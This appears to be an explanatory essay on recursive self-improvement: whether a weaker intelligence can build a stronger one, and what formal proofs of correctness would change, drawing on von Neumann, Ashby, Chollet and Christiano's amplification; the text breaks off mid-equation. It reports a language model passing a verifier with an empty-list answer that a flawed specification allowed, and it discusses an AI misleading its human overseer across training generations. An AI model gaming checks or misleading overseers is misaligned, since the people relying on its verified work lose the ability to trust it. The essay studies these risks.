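# Can a weaker intelligence build a stronger one, and what would a mathematical proof of correctness change?

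## What the question asks: weaker, stronger, build and prove

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a machine could build a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities would also surpass them at designing machines. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In this argument people build the first such machine, so the sequence can begin only if a weaker intelligence can build a stronger one.

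Formal verification is a branch of computer science in which people specify precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that a model of the program does it. It matters here because a system that produces another (the builder) may be able to check a proof about its product (the successor) even if it cannot understand how the successor works.

### An exchange from 2010

An online discussion in 2010 connected the two subjects. An essay on an internet forum had argued that each noticeable gain in capability requires roughly doubling the resources used, so machines improving machines would produce steady growth rather than an explosion. In the comments, one reader wondered whether verification would require still more resources. If every machine had to establish that its successor was safe, it might first need to gather large resources without the successor's help.

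Another reader answered that simulation would never settle the matter, since nobody can simulate all possible inputs. The machine would need a symbolic proof, the reader said, and checking such a proof is almost trivial. (No program can decide for every program whether it stops, a result known as the halting problem, but this doesn't prevent checking a program that comes with its own proof.) The answer surprised the questioner, who had assumed that no intelligence could readily verify another a level above it, because humans had needed science, industry and computers before they could prove some modern theorems.

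The reply corrected the questioner, who had mistaken a claim about checking a *proof* that code is correct for a claim about checking the *code*. Someone given only the code has to figure out whether it works and why. If they also have a proof, they have to confirm that each step follows from the ones before, because whoever wrote the proof has already done the hard work.

The second reader then conjectured that the difference is small in practice, because code is almost never correct unless its author has at least a sketch of a proof in mind. That is plausible for handwritten code, but much less so for a neural network, whose developers find millions or billions of numerical settings by training and have no sketch of why those settings work.

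### What "stronger" can mean

Speed is the simplest sense of "stronger". A program on a processor twice as fast returns the same answers in half the time. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. He also treats the "speed explosion", in which faster machines shorten the time needed to design still faster ones, as logically distinct from Good's intelligence explosion. The distinction between speed and intelligence is somewhat less clear when a program has a deadline. A chess program with more computing power looks further ahead before its clock runs out. The 2010 essay relied on this case, in which each doubling of power adds about the same number of rating points.

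A system can also be stronger by doing more kinds of things. A program that plays chess, go and shogi has a wider range than one that plays only chess, even if the two are equals at chess. A system's capability is its range together with the difficulty of the tasks it can manage at all. Its reliability is how often it succeeds at the tasks it is able to do. Two transcription programs may handle the same recordings, but one makes an error every twenty words and the other every thousand. Finally, a system can be stronger because it has more information. A chess program given a table with the outcome of every position of seven pieces or fewer will play those endings perfectly, with no change to how it searches.

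The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of his book on the subject. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects working together, and is good at tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice. The collective form is a problem for the view that strength can come only from something at least as strong, because adding members or organizing them better improves the whole without changing any member.

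Machines often beat their builders at particular tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies better than the engineers who designed it, and strong chess programs beat the programmers who wrote them, though neither machine outperforms its makers in general. These examples disprove the crudest version of the impossibility claim, that nothing can beat its maker at anything. But they do little to support Good's argument, which requires a machine to beat its makers at one specific task, designing machines.

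Chalmers makes that dependence explicit by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires a capacity G such that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires that we can create systems with more G than we have, and that some other capacity H, one that people care about, rises when G rises far enough. Programming ability could serve as G and some kind of reasoning as H. Whether H follows G has to be examined for each H, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. This version is more useful because it replaces a dispute about what intelligence is with a question about two abilities that someone could try to measure.

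### What "build" can mean

Chalmers names direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation as routes to human-level artificial intelligence. For this question, the important difference between them is how much the builder has to understand.

When most people hear "build", they picture design with understanding, as when a programmer writes a tax calculator from the tax rules and can explain why each line is there. Search requires less understanding. An engineer can have a computer vary the shape of an antenna at random, simulate each variant and keep the best. The engineer has to recognize a good antenna but doesn't have to think of one. In training, a developer feeds a neural network thousands of labeled images of handwritten digits while a fixed rule adjusts the network's settings to reduce its errors. The developer gets a working digit reader but no list of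 the rules it uses. A builder can also assemble existing parts. A language model connected to an ordinary calculator gets sums right that the model alone gets wrong, though whoever connected them may understand only the connection.

The idea that a builder cannot build something stronger than itself is most persuasive when the builder must design the method, since it is hard to write down a method one does not have. It is much less persuasive when the builder supplies only a test or a set of examples.

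Chalmers also asks whether a method is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems by doing so. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence without parents needing to know how a brain works, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point improving it makes the copy more faithful but not more intelligent. Chalmers expects learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can keep improving the algorithm and running it for longer.

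### Specification, proof and checker

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. Sorting is the standard classroom example. Pomona College's course notes define a correct sorting algorithm as a function *f* that meets two conditions for every list *a* of natural numbers:

- *f*(*a*) is in order: whenever position *i* comes before position *j*, the item at *i* is no larger than the item at *j*;
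- *f*(*a*) is a permutation of *a*: it contains the same items, each the same number of times.

Given 3, 1, 3, the only acceptable answer is 1, 3, 3.

Testing the program on a few lists leaves almost all possible inputs untried, since there are about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. A proof covers all of them. It is a finite series of statements ending in the one to be proved, and each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows the rules, which doesn't require understanding why the sorting program works. Somebody still has to trust the checker, and a third participant in the 2010 discussion described the usual solution, which is to keep the checker small enough for people to read and understand.

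A test is *sound* if it never accepts something bad and *complete* if it never rejects something good. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every proof is sound and one that accepts every proof is complete. These terms also apply to a specification, which is a test of a program's outputs.

If we drop the permutation condition and require only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list passes. The proof is valid and one line long, because a list is out of order only if two of its items are in the wrong positions, and the empty list has no items. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* has a variant in which the program overwrites an array of *n* items with the numbers 1 to *n*. That output is in order and has the right length, so adding a condition about length would not rule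 out this program.

This happens outside classrooms. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs that they are correct, reports a task whose specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. A language model answered with a function that always returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. This specification did include a condition about items, but the condition was wrong. It required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An "exactly when" statement holds if both halves are false, and for the empty list both are false for every number. The condition therefore allows any selection from the input without repeats. For the input 5, 3, 5 it would allow 3, 5, which is right, but also 3 alone, 5 alone, or nothing. The task file contained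 a sample test with its expected answer, and running it would have exposed the fault, but the test was in a comment, which the checker ignores.

The checker made no mistake in this case. It was sound, and the specification was not.

The vocabulary in this literature is unsettled. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code that comes with specifications and proofs, calls a postcondition (a condition on a program's output) unsound if it accepts incorrect outputs and incomplete if it rejects valid ones, and this report does the same. *VERINA* also calls a precondition, which restricts the inputs, incomplete if it lets bad inputs in. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) calls a set of postconditions incomplete when it overlooks some of what a program does, which is close to the opposite of *VERINA*'s meaning for postconditions. *A benchmark for vericoding* likewise classes the empty-list case as an incomplete specification.

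Verification alone does not catch a specification that is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition that covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepted this specification for the correct program, and it would also accept the specification "true", which places no requirement on the result.

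A specification can also be too strict. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes one that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote for a task about finding a longest string. It compiled without errors but imposed an unintended constraint on the position of the answer. Such a constraint can exclude correct programs, which is a nuisance, but a specification that is too weak, like the one that accepts the empty list, is worse for anyone deciding whether to trust a successor.

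### Three claims

People who argue about whether a weaker intelligence can build a stronger one often mean different things. One claim is that a builder can produce a stronger successor at all. Another is that the builder can know the successor is better. The most ambitious is that the builder and its successors can safely repeat the process.

A builder can produce something without knowing how good it is. If it generates programs at random, it might produce an excellent one and be unable to pick it out from the rest. Chalmers's version of Good's argument doesn't require this knowledge. It assumes that each machine has the capacity to create a better one, but no premise covers how a machine would recognize the better one.

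Proof mainly affects what we can know, and only to the extent that someone can state what "better" means. Two conditions are enough to define correct sorting, and in chess one can at least count wins. Nobody has a comparable statement for "a better scientist" or "a wiser adviser", and *POSTCONDBENCH* notes that formal specifications are scarce even for ordinary software, because writing them takes time and expertise. A new sorting program can also be proved correct and still be slower than the old one, so a builder that wants proof of improvement must include the comparison in the specification.

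Repeating the improvement over many generations requires a further assumption. Chalmers identifies the crucial one as a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He allows that it may fail. If a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started. A constant gain of 10 percent per generation would multiply the starting level by more than 13,000 in a hundred generations.

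That arithmetic does not address safety. To address doubts that proportionality holds for every possible system, Chalmers suggests restricting the argument to systems with some property φ, where a system with φ *can* always produce a more intelligent one that also has φ. If φ is "safe to run", this condition is too weak, because a machine that can produce a safe successor may also produce an unsafe one. Safe repetition requires that a system with φ produce *only* successors with φ. Even if each step has just an independent 1 percent chance of a harmful change that nobody notices, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without one is about 37 percent.

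## Arguments that no builder can exceed itself

Some people dispute even the most modest of the three claims, that a builder can produce a stronger successor at all. Some base their argument on the complexity of machines or on a theorem about information. Others argue that nobody can build what they do not understand, or point out that no human being has yet built a stronger successor alone.

### Machines make only simpler machines

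The mathematician John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk he gave in 1948, set out the complexity argument in order to answer it. It has three steps:

1. If machine A can make machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B.
2. A must also contain the machinery that reads the description and carries it out.
3. A therefore contains everything in B and something more, so complexity falls from each machine to the next.

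Factories seem to confirm the claim that no builder can exceed itself. Von Neumann observed in lectures from 1949 that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes (*Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, edited by Arthur Burks and published posthumously in 1966). Living things contradict the claim, because organisms produce organisms as complex as themselves, and over long periods simple ones have had far more elaborate descendants. Von Neumann remarked that anyone can adopt either view within a minute and find it obvious.

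He used "complication" to mean what a thing can do, rather than how intricate it is. This is close to capability, but he admitted that nobody knew how to measure it, so he counted parts instead.

His answer was a machine that could, in principle, do what the argument forbids. It floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, switches, muscles that contract, and devices that weld or cut. A chain of girders, with a side piece present or absent at each joint, serves as a punched tape for storing descriptions. The machine consists of three devices:

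- a constructor *A*, which takes the description φ(*X*) of any machine *X* and builds *X* from the floating parts, using up the description as it goes;
- a copier *B*, which turns one description into two;
- a controller *C*, which switches *A* and *B* on in the right order and releases the product.

Suppose someone gives *A* + *B* + *C* the description φ(*X*). The controller has the copier make two copies of it and then has the constructor build *X* from one of them. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to *X* and releases the pair.

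Now let *X* be *A* + *B* + *C*. The machine builds another *A* + *B* + *C* and gives it a description of *A* + *B* + *C*, so it has reproduced. This is not circular, because von Neumann had defined all three devices to work for any *X* before he chose this one. The parent has no description left, but Burks pointed out that a copier making three copies would solve that.

The last step is to add another device, *D*, to the description. If *A* + *B* + *C* carries φ(*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*), it builds *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* and passes on the description. *D* can be any machine that can be made from the available parts. If it is an adding machine, the offspring can add even though its parent cannot.

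The argument goes wrong in its third step. The constructor and the copier don't have to grow when the product does, because a longer description supplies the extra complexity. But von Neumann conceded that a description of *X* is as complex as *X*, so a critic can count the description as part of the parent and say that nothing new has appeared. The critic has a point about complexity but is wrong about ability, since the instructions for building an adding machine can't add numbers.

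The critic can still ask where the description of *D* came from. New features arise in von Neumann's design only by accident. A random change to one of the three working devices usually stops the machine from reproducing properly, and a change to the description of those devices can leave the next generation unable to reproduce. But a change to the description of *D* produces a line of machines that reproduce as before and carry a modified device, *D*′, though nothing in the design makes *D*′ better than *D*.

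Von Neumann also explained why machine tools seem to support the view that no builder can exceed itself. He proposed that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, while those above this threshold can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". A lathe is below the threshold because it cannot read a description of a lathe, collect the parts or copy the description. He thought the minimum was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

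The idea of the threshold is better supported than the number. Once a machine can follow any description, it can build increasingly complex products without being improved itself.

Von Neumann left his later, more detailed design unfinished, and Burks completed it for a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states. In the manuscript, von Neumann concludes that machines can reproduce themselves. He is much more cautious about whether they can evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones, since that question needed a clearer definition of "efficiency". His construction refutes the claim that a machine can make only simpler machines, but it doesn't establish that a line of machines will improve.

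### Information cannot be created

The critic who counts the description as part of the parent can make a more careful argument with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Write *K*(*y*) for the Kolmogorov complexity of *y*. Suppose a deterministic program *p* receives an input *x*, takes in nothing else, and prints *y*. Then

*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*x*) + *c*,

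where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p* or *x*. To see why, take the shortest program that produces *p*, the shortest program that produces *x*, and a fixed piece of code that runs the first result on the second. Together they print *y*, so the shortest program for *y* cannot be longer than the three combined. (In this form the bound assumes programs that mark where they end. Otherwise it needs a small extra term.)

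The next step in the argument is that an artificial intelligence is a program, so a closed builder can't write a successor much more complex than itself and its input combined, and therefore can't write a stronger one.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure ability. For example, the table of chess endings with seven pieces or fewer fills many terabytes, but its complexity is tiny because a short program could regenerate it by working backward from every checkmate. Adding the table to a chess program barely changes the program's complexity but makes its play in those endings perfect. A million random digits have about as much complexity as a string of that length can have, but no ability.

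The table contributes computation that somebody has already done. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so it does not distinguish a program that could work out the right move in a trillion years from one that has the answer ready, although that difference decides who wins a timed game.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing time. Epiplexity, its measure of the structure this observer can learn, is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data while running within the observer's time limit. The bits that program leaves unexplained count as noise to the observer. A good pseudorandom number generator may be a few lines long, but its output is noise to an observer who lacks the time to find its starting value. Under these definitions, a deterministic computation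 *can* create information for a limited observer. That fits the chess table well, though epiplexity measures what can be learned from data, not how capable a system is.

### Builders that take in information

The argument also assumes that the builder and its product are closed systems that take in nothing from outside. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) answered a version of the argument that people still use. In this version, a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can.

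Ashby compared this argument to that of a medieval engineer who knows that no lever or pulley gives out more work than a person puts in, and who concludes that no machine can amplify human power. A stoker now keeps a whole factory running by shoveling coal into a furnace, where the burning coal provides the power to turn the wheels. Both stages conserve energy, but the second draws on a much larger supply.

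He thought intelligence could work the same way because he regarded it as appropriate selection. Producing candidate answers is easy. He calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces a given trigonometric identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. But it also produces every false variation, so it can't be used to find out which version is true.

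In Ashby's example of amplified selection, he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, which is a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, so Ashby's one bit has determined a selection of 15.6 bits.

In this example, the directory supplied the extra bits. Ashby's amplifier stays within the Kolmogorov bound because it adds a large input to a small program, but that input is enough to defeat the objection about designers. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's papers, draws the same conclusion from another of his essays, on whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer. The introduction argues that the true designer of a machine that learns from experience is the combination of its maker and the environment that sends it information.

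*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an even simpler example. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This is one half before any tosses and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule fits on one line and contains no information about this particular coin, but it ends up predicting the coin well because it uses the results of earlier tosses.

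### A limit that does hold

Laplace's rule can learn how often heads comes up, but not a pattern in the tosses. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads settles near one half, while a person soon predicts every toss. Yudkowsky uses such cases to rank predictors by how many kinds of sequence they can learn. He places Solomonoff induction far above people. It is an idealized method that can learn any sequence a program can generate, but no computer can run it.

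In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg showed that no predictor that computers *can* run is both very general and simple. He considered predictors that guess the next bit of an infinite sequence from the bits so far, and counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He proved that any such predictor able to learn every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

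For any predictor *p*, the proof constructs a sequence that *p* gets wrong at every step. Each bit is the opposite of *p*'s guess, so if *p* guesses 1, the next bit is 0. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a short piece of code that reverses its guesses, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than *p*. If *p* can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*, so *p* can't be much simpler than *n*. Legg also showed that some predictors with this power need only slightly more than *n* bits.

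Once *n* is large enough, a formal system that proves only truths can't prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, even if the predictor does. Suppose the system could prove this. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one of this kind, and prints the predictor in it. The program needs only the system's axioms and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits to write down. But by Legg's first result, the predictor has a complexity of about *n*, and for large *n* a program that short can't print anything that complex. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

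Legg's first result and the Kolmogorov bound together imply that a closed builder of complexity *k* cannot output a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity much greater than *k*.

Even this ceiling doesn't rule out a builder exceeding itself, because the ceiling depends on the length of the builder's program, not on how well the builder predicts. A program that stores an excellent predictor and prints it may be unable to predict anything itself. The theorem also applies only to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to the limit, including sequences designed to defeat the predictor. A predictor of rainfall or English prose doesn't have to meet that standard. Information from outside can also raise the ceiling, though the builder can't learn from random bits alone which predictors qualify.

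### A builder must understand or simulate its product

A builder might have all the information it needs and still not know how to use it. Some people argue that you must know what a mind will do in order to build it. They say you can know this only by understanding how the mind works or by simulating it, and that no mind can understand or simulate one greater than itself.

The premise that a builder must know what its product will do is false for quite simple machines. Von Neumann's constructor follows its instructions without understanding any of them. Ashby described a real machine, the Homeostat, whose designer specified a condition for it to reach and left the method open. Its four boxes of components acted on one another through feedback, and each box moved a needle. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine kept changing its internal settings until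 they were. The settings came from a table of random numbers that provided about 300,000 combinations, and the designer had not worked out which would restore stability.

Steadying four needles is much simpler than thinking, and blind trial quickly becomes hopeless. Ashby gave the example of a problem with a thousand components that can each take a hundred values. A searcher who has to try every combination faces 100<sup>1000</sup> of them. If each component can be tested separately, the search needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one trial per second. So a builder can use search in place of understanding, but whether the search takes a day or longer than the age of the universe depends on how far the problem can be divided into parts that can be tested separately.

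The premise about simulation is also flawed, because a weaker system can simulate a stronger one if it has the stronger system's description, enough storage and enough time. Von Neumann recounted Alan Turing's result that a single computing machine can imitate every other, including machines twice its size and complexity, by reading a description of the other machine and following it step by step. Likewise, a clerk with a pencil could carry out the instructions of a chess program that would easily beat the clerk. One move might take centuries, and simulating the program would not make the clerk a stronger player.

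Understanding is harder to achieve. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in 1517 who was shown the design for an air conditioner with a compressor could not recognize it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature and pressure of a gas are related. But if they built it from the plans, they could feel the cold air.

Von Neumann raised a further difficulty for the view that a builder must first understand what it builds. We can describe how to recognize a triangle, but the description keeps growing as we add triangles with curved sides, incomplete sides or only a shaded interior. He suspected that for something as broad as our ability to see that two shapes are alike, the simplest description might be the wiring of the visual brain. If he was right, a full description of what such a system does would be longer than the plans for building it, and a builder with the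 plans could build it without that description.

The argument is much stronger when it concerns what a builder can know. The household of 1517 could tell that the room was cooler, but could not predict what would happen if the coolant leaked. Samuel Alexander has proved that if one idealized reasoning machine knows certain things about another, the first must rank above the second on a scale he defines. His theorem limits what a builder can know about its successor, but leaves open what the builder can make.

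### No single brain has done it

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued from history instead in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In its central passage, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he wrote that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If a single person could do it in a lifetime, he argued, it would have happened by now. In another passage, which the blog *Morning Coffee* quotes, he extended this to machines, writing that superhuman AIs will be no more able than we are to develop AIs greater than themselves, since no intelligent entity we know of has ever done so.

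Chollet expects that civilization as a whole, with its books, computers and mathematics, may build superhuman AI over long periods. But he denies that one such machine could then do alone what had taken a civilization.

The weakest step is the inference from "nobody has done it" to "nobody can". A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objects that this reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem. In 1902, billions of people had lived and none had made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane. Chollet's sample also doesn't amount to billions of trials, because nearly everyone in it died before computers existed and hardly any of the rest have tried to design an intelligence.

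Requiring the builder to work "on its own" is also odd, because no person has designed an airliner alone. If our abilities lie mostly in our shared tools, as Chollet believes, a machine that can read our papers and run our software has those tools too.

Yudkowsky's reply concentrates on the step from people to machines. He argues that Chollet's conclusion requires something like the premise that if human civilization works hard on a problem and gets to a certain point, no single agent can get much further alone. Chess already refuted that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Go refuted it more dramatically when the program AlphaGo Zero, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky asks what would make AI design an exception to this pattern.

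One fairly good possible answer is that Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself and score the result without outside help. A new AI design has to be trained and tested before anyone knows whether it is better, which can be slow and expensive. But this argument is only about how fast AI can improve. Yudkowsky accepts a version of it, guessing that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster.

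He also denies that groups of people are as formidable as their numbers suggest. In the game Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, but it illustrates how badly people combine their thinking when they can communicate only by talking and typing.

His comparison with chimpanzees seems to me the most damaging to Chollet's argument. Humans all have brains of roughly the same size and design, so what individual humans have achieved is weak evidence of what a different design could do. No chimpanzee has come close to building a rocket, but somebody who inferred from this that no primate could reach the Moon would have been wrong.

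The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic to Chollet and agreed that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence over history. But he disagreed with Chollet's claim that science progresses at a steady rate even though it constantly improves its own tools. Barak thinks progress has accelerated because each advance helps to produce others. For example, quantum physics helped people build better computers, and computer simulations now help physicists. He added that simulating even average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate discovery.

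It hardly matters on Barak's account whether one brain could design a better one, though he does not address the question directly. Chollet expects a lone brain to fail at this and a civilization to succeed. A machine that could run as a large population, with its own instruments and libraries, would resemble the civilization much more than the lone brain.

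## How a builder can produce ability it lacks

A builder can search for what it can't design by generating many candidates and keeping those that pass a test, as the engineer did with the antennas. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that changes its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks, also works this way.

### Search and selection

Evolution produces ability without understanding. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes create variants, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Each generation starts from the survivors of the last, so an eye doesn't have to appear in a single jump. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful, and a patch in a shallow pit is a little more useful because it shows roughly where the light comes from. Humans descend from organisms without nervous systems, so a process with no intelligence can produce intelligence.

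But selection keeps whatever passes the test, and reproduction isn't a test of intelligence. Several populations of fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes over many generations. A builder who wants a particular result therefore has to choose the test carefully.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and a test passes every good candidate but also passes one bad candidate in 1,000. A million candidates include 100 good and 999,900 bad. The test accepts all 100 good candidates and about 1,000 bad ones, so only about 9 percent of the accepted candidates are good.

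More generally, let *g* be the share of candidates that are good, *t* the share of good candidates that the test passes, and *f* the share of bad candidates that it passes. The good share of the accepted candidates is

*gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

Generating more candidates doesn't raise this share, because it adds good and bad ones in the same proportion. A sounder test does raise it. If the test wrongly passed only one bad candidate in a million, it would accept 100 good candidates and about one bad one, so 99 percent would be good. If this stricter test were also incomplete and rejected half of the good candidates, it would accept 50 good ones and one bad one. The builder would have to search for longer, but 98 percent of the accepted candidates would still be good. An unsound test is worse, because it can leave the builder with mostly bad products and no way to tell which they are.

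The formula also implies that the test has to improve as the goal gets harder, because good candidates usually become rarer. Even if the test passes every good candidate, most of those it accepts will be good only if *f* is smaller than *g*. If only one candidate in ten million is good, a test that wrongly passes one bad candidate in a million accepts about ten bad candidates for every good one.

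Repeating a test doesn't help if the same bad candidates pass each time, but adding a different test does if the two rarely make the same mistakes. If two tests each pass one bad candidate in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad candidate in a million will pass both. However, a longer search for good candidates is also more likely to find a bad one that exploits a flaw in the test, such as the empty list that the language model gave as its answer to a sorting task.

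Some problems have a very good test for whether a solution works. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that kernels suit AI-driven research unusually well because the results are easy to verify. A kernel is code that maps an operation such as matrix multiplication onto a particular chip. A developer can run a new kernel, compare its output with the old one's and time it. In mathematics, a person has often had to check the result, which is slower. Clark describes a project in which mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one of them of mild wider interest.

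### Training a fast learner on a slow search

A builder that relies on selection has to search again for every new problem. It can save much of that work by training a learner on what the search found. The learner's quick guesses then make the next search better, and the builder can repeat the cycle.

The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and go that David Silver and colleagues at Google's DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2018. They gave it the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability *P*(*a*) for each legal move *a*, along with a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. The network starts with random settings, so its first estimates are worthless. They improve through a loop:

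1. In each position, the program simulates 800 lines of play. It favors moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has hardly tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program credits that value to the moves that led there.
2. The program then plays a move, favoring the ones it explored most. Write π(*a*) for the share of the exploration that went to move *a*.
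3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *P*(*a*), plus a small penalty on large settings. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its probabilities approach the choices that the search made.
5. The program plays more games with the updated network.

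Each simulation is weak because it relies on a fast guess, but together the simulations usually find a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then teaches the network to make nearly the same choice immediately. In DeepMind's 2017 results for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

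AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training. The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialized processors were generating the games, and the full nine-hour run took 44 million of them. In a match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. (Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own in 2020, and its current versions are much stronger than the one that lost.)

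Nobody at DeepMind could have taught AlphaZero to play at the level it reached. Its developers supplied the rules, a learning procedure and a lot of computing power. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the search will overrate it too for a while. But the rules determine the result of every game, so the side in such positions will keep losing, and training on those results will correct the network.

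### Amplification

Most tasks have no rules that determine whether a result is good. In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed using a person's judgment instead. An AI agent called Arthur would take whichever action its human overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. This works best if Hugh is very capable, which is a problem if Arthur is meant to surpass him.

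Christiano's solution was to let Arthur help. With enough time to think, Hugh can oversee an agent slightly more capable than he is. While he considers a proposed action, he can also ask another copy of Arthur for advice, perhaps about what might go wrong. Hugh has to rate only some of the actions, because a model can learn from those ratings to predict the rest. Arthur's advice is not much use at first, but as Arthur learns, the two together become a more capable overseer for its later training. Christiano thought this could continue until the limit was the available technology rather than the overseer's ability.

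He later developed the idea into a more general method called amplification. Let *H* be a person and *X*<sub>*n*</sub> the current AI assistant. To answer a hard question, *H* splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of *X*<sub>*n*</sub>, and combines the answers. This is slow, so developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly:

*X*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = Train(Amplify(*H*, *X*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

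If an assistant can summarize one chapter of a contract but can't check a whole contract for contradictions, a lawyer could have one copy of it list the obligations in each chapter and other copies compare the lists in pairs. A new assistant trained on the results could check a whole contract in one go. The lawyer could then use copies of the new assistant to compare forty contracts before a merger. This process has the same structure as AlphaZero's, with the lawyer and the copies in place of the search.

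Amplification needs questions that people know how to divide into smaller ones. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried it on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The system learned to solve them even though its training didn't use the correct answers. But programmers know how to divide these problems. It is much less clear that anyone could do the same for a question like which of two research projects is more promising, since experts often can't explain how they reach such judgments.

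### Whether errors accumulate

One objection is that amplification has no independent check like the rules of chess. If Arthur misleads Hugh, Hugh's ratings will be wrong, and the next Arthur will learn from those ratings and then advise Hugh. Small risks compound over many generations. Clark calculates that an alignment technique that is 99.9 percent accurate would be only about 61 percent accurate after 500 generations.

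That calculation assumes that each generation inherits every earlier mistake and repairs none. Christiano's side replies that the person takes part in every round and, together with the assistants, should be better at spotting mistakes than the assistant that made them.

A small model shows what this disagreement depends on. Let *e*<sub>*n*</sub> be the share of answers that generation *n* gets wrong. Suppose each round multiplies the inherited errors by *r*, while imperfect training adds a share *d* of new ones:

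*e*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *re*<sub>*n*</sub> + *d*.

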